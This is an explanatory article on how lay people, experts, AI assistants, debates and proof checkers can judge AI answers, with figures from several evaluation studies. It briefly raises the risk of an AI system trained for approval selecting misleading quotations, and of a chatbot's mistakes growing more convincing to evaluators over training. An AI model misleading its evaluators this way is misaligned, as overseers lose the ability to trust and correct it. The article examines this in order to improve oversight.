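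However, a third source in the same output gives the usual range for fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. At 5 mg, 100 g would supply only 12.5% of the daily requirement. The fact-checker left this range out of its explanation and reported 95% confidence. A lay evaluator who judged the whole sentence would probably approve it from general knowledge. After splitting it, the same person can see that the verdict depends on how much vitamin C the strawberries contain, and can look for a better source.

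#### Who chooses the parts?

Evaluators can also split their judgement into a checklist. For the tenant's question about rent, they might check whether the answer includes the jurisdiction whose law applies, advice to give written notice, and a warning about eviction. A lay evaluator can check each item by reading the answer. But only someone who knows housing law would know that written notice belongs on the list.

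In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how much work this can take. Their company, Forum AI, spent several hundred hours interviewing experts in various fields about how they judge AI output. It turned their reasoning into written standards, and treated lasting disagreement about a standard as a sign that its wording might be unclear. When AI judges applied the standards to AI answers about the news, they came close to the experts' consensus. They scored 0.81 and 0.97 on source quality and 0.86 on neutrality, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed problems and false alarms lower the score.

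These results suggest that experts can sometimes put their knowledge into a checklist once instead of judging every answer themselves. But the results come from a company testing its own method, and since AI judges applied the standards, they don't show that lay people could have applied them.

#### Does splitting help?

The evidence for splitting is much weaker than the evidence for feedback. Jain and colleagues showed some raters sentences split into claims, with an AI fact-checker's sources, explanation and verdict for each claim. On sentences the AI was unsure about, these raters were right 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI's verdicts may have misled raters and hidden a benefit from the splitting. A test that gave raters only the list of claims would be more informative.

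Small mistakes can add up when an answer is split into many claims and each is judged separately. Suppose an evaluator correctly approves 95% of true claims and catches 80% of false ones. An answer with ten true claims passes only if the evaluator approves all ten, which happens about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If one of the ten claims is false, the evaluator rejects the answer about 87% of the time. Splitting therefore lets this evaluator stop most wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject four in ten correct ones. Checking each rejected claim a second time would recover many of those correct answers.

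An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is correct. It might say that landlords must repair boilers, that some places let tenants withhold rent when repairs are late, and that many tenants have done so successfully. All three statements could be true, but a tenant who lives somewhere that forbids withholding rent could face eviction for acting on the answer. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, so someone has to ask what the reader will conclude and what the answer has left out.

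Some tasks are hard to split into parts. Rosenthal and colleagues say that their annotators could not divide up a conversation without harming its flow, because each question depends on the earlier ones. The researchers did think that writing the opening question could be a separate task.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

An AI assistant can search for evidence much faster than a person, but it can also mislead. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance, each with a different group of about 72 raters. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right 60.5% of the time.

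| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Seeing the AI's verdict helped people a great deal when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than they would have alone, even though the instructions had warned them several times that the AI could be wrong. Showing the AI's confidence along with its verdict also led people to rely on the AI too much.

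Raters who saw only search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusion. Quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong, perhaps because an AI can find a useful page and then misread it. This might not hold for a system that has learned to win approval, since it could select quotations that favour a wrong answer. The physicians described earlier were much more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation.

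Jain and colleagues then gave search results and quotations to the raters in their combined system, in which people judge only these 280 sentences and the AI judges the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part in this one.

In a later round with more practised raters, quotations no longer made a clear difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combined system reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations, so practice had produced most of the improvement that the assistant produced earlier. A developer who tests an assistant on new evaluators should test it again after a few months.

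### Critics and debate

An AI critic could help lay evaluators, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. One such critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, looks for mistakes in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also say that a critic that reports more flaws tends to invent more of them. A lay evaluator would have to recognise the invented flaws, which may be as hard as judging the original answer.

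*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge better after seeing both sides. In the study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They were more accurate than the other half when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

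This can happen because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If evaluators' accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, their overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but a drop of only 3.3 points on the other three-quarters cancels that gain. Assistance that teaches people to doubt an AI can therefore fail to improve overall accuracy if it also makes them slightly more doubtful of correct answers.

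In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people could research GPT-4's longer answers online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them, but did no better overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People with time and a search engine may not look for evidence against an answer they already believe.

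#### AI systems that argue with each other

In a debate, two copies of an AI system defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that the truthful side has an advantage because it can expose its opponent's lies. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a person who always trusts the adviser will be right half the time.

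*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier debate trials as mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Debate beat consultancy in a 2023 trial by Michael and colleagues, but the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When debaters have no extra information, debate has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly.

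The table shows three more recent trials with lay judges.

| Questions | Debate | One AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about | 67.3% → 64.9% | 67.3% → 69.8% |

The COVID-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whose judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. The judges were about 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

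The figures for science and technology come from Carro and colleagues. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short arguments about topics such as supersonic aircraft, and each judge read one debate. The improvement is probably real, but 57.6% is a low score for a choice between two statements. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges did not clearly improve on related questions that the debate did not cover.

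The fact-checking figures come from Jain and colleagues, who compared separate groups instead of testing the same people before and after. Their "debate" consisted of two long AI reports that reached opposite verdicts. Neither change in that row is statistically significant. Raters who read the two reports were no less accurate when the AI was wrong, but no more accurate when it was right. The reports may have been so long that raters ignored them.

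These trials show that debate can be safer than a single adviser who is wrong half the time, but a developer's alternative to debate is often an AI system that is usually right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose the correct statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people did after reading one. Debate is most relevant when nobody knows whether to trust the AI system's verdict, and even a modest improvement could matter then.

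### Proof checkers

For some tasks, a computer can judge the part that lay people can't. A person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean then confirms that each step follows from the rules, so the evaluator doesn't need to understand the proof. Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a written specification.

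The evaluator still has to know whether the formal statement matches what people wanted to prove. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that no customer can withdraw more than their account holds. A programmer writes sums of money as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and asks an AI system to prove that the balance minus the withdrawal is never negative. Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 30 − 50 equals 0. The statement is therefore true for any withdrawal, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. But the proof doesn't show that the bank will refuse to pay £50 from an account that holds £30.

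A proof can also be useless because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Finding such problems takes knowledge of both Lean and the subject. The statement is often much shorter than the proof, so an expert has less to read. But a lay evaluator who sees only that Lean accepted the proof can't tell whether it proves the intended claim.

### Sending each item to the right evaluator

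Developers don't have to choose one kind of evaluator for a whole project. They can send each item to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly, which is called routing. If people judge a share $s$ of the items with accuracy $h$, and an AI rater judges the rest with accuracy $m$, then:

$$\text{combined accuracy} = s\,h + (1-s)\,m$$

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people judged 280 of 1,918 sentences, so $s$ was 0.146. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the rest. When the raters' majority was right on 84.5% of their sentences, the formula gives 0.146 × 0.845 + 0.854 × 0.924, or about 0.912. This matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding.

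The formula gives a combined accuracy of only 93.5% even if people had judged all 280 sentences correctly, because the AI was wrong about roughly 125 others. It was fairly confident about those, so no person saw them. Routing by confidence works only if the AI is usually unsure when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

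Experts cost more than lay evaluators, so a developer also has to consider how much each correction is worth. Suppose a lay evaluator is right 90% of the time on simple claims and 60% on legal conclusions, while a lawyer is right 95% of the time on simple claims and 90% on legal conclusions. Sending 100 simple claims to the lawyer prevents about five mistakes, but sending 100 legal conclusions prevents about 30. A lawyer with time for only 100 items should usually judge the legal conclusions.

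### Choosing evaluators for a task

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about withholding rent. The developer could choose evaluators in six steps.

1. Decide what would make each judgement right. Whether a tenant may withhold rent is a question of law, but whether the answer is clear and considerate is for tenants to judge. The developer should ask about these separately, because a single preference label would mix them.

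2. Automate whatever a computer can check. No program can reliably settle the legal question, but a simple one can confirm that a link works and that a quoted passage really appears in the statute.

3. Ask an expert to choose the parts. A housing lawyer writes a checklist that covers the relevant place, written notice, the risk of eviction and anything important that an answer might omit. Lay evaluators see the checklist and the relevant passages of law, but not an AI system's verdict.

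4. Test the possible evaluators on the same answers. Lawyers prepare gold labels for 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, including some that are wrong but sound confident. Suppose lay evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones without the checklist, but 85% and 35% with it. The reward for being correct, $a - b$, rises from 0.10 to 0.50. With 100 wrong answers, the 35% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, which is precise enough to show that the checklist helped.

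5. Route each part according to the results. Tenants judge clarity and tone, and trained lay evaluators check whether the sources support the claims. Since lay evaluators still approve about a third of the wrong answers, lawyers decide whether the overall advice is right. If there are too many answers for the lawyers to read, they take those on which the lay evaluators and an AI rater disagree, together with a random sample of the rest.

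6. Repeat the test after each round of training, using new answers from the updated chatbot. If lay evaluators now approve 60% of its wrong answers instead of 35%, the chatbot's mistakes have become more convincing. The developer should stop training on those verdicts until the lawyers have found out what the evaluators are missing and revised the checklist.
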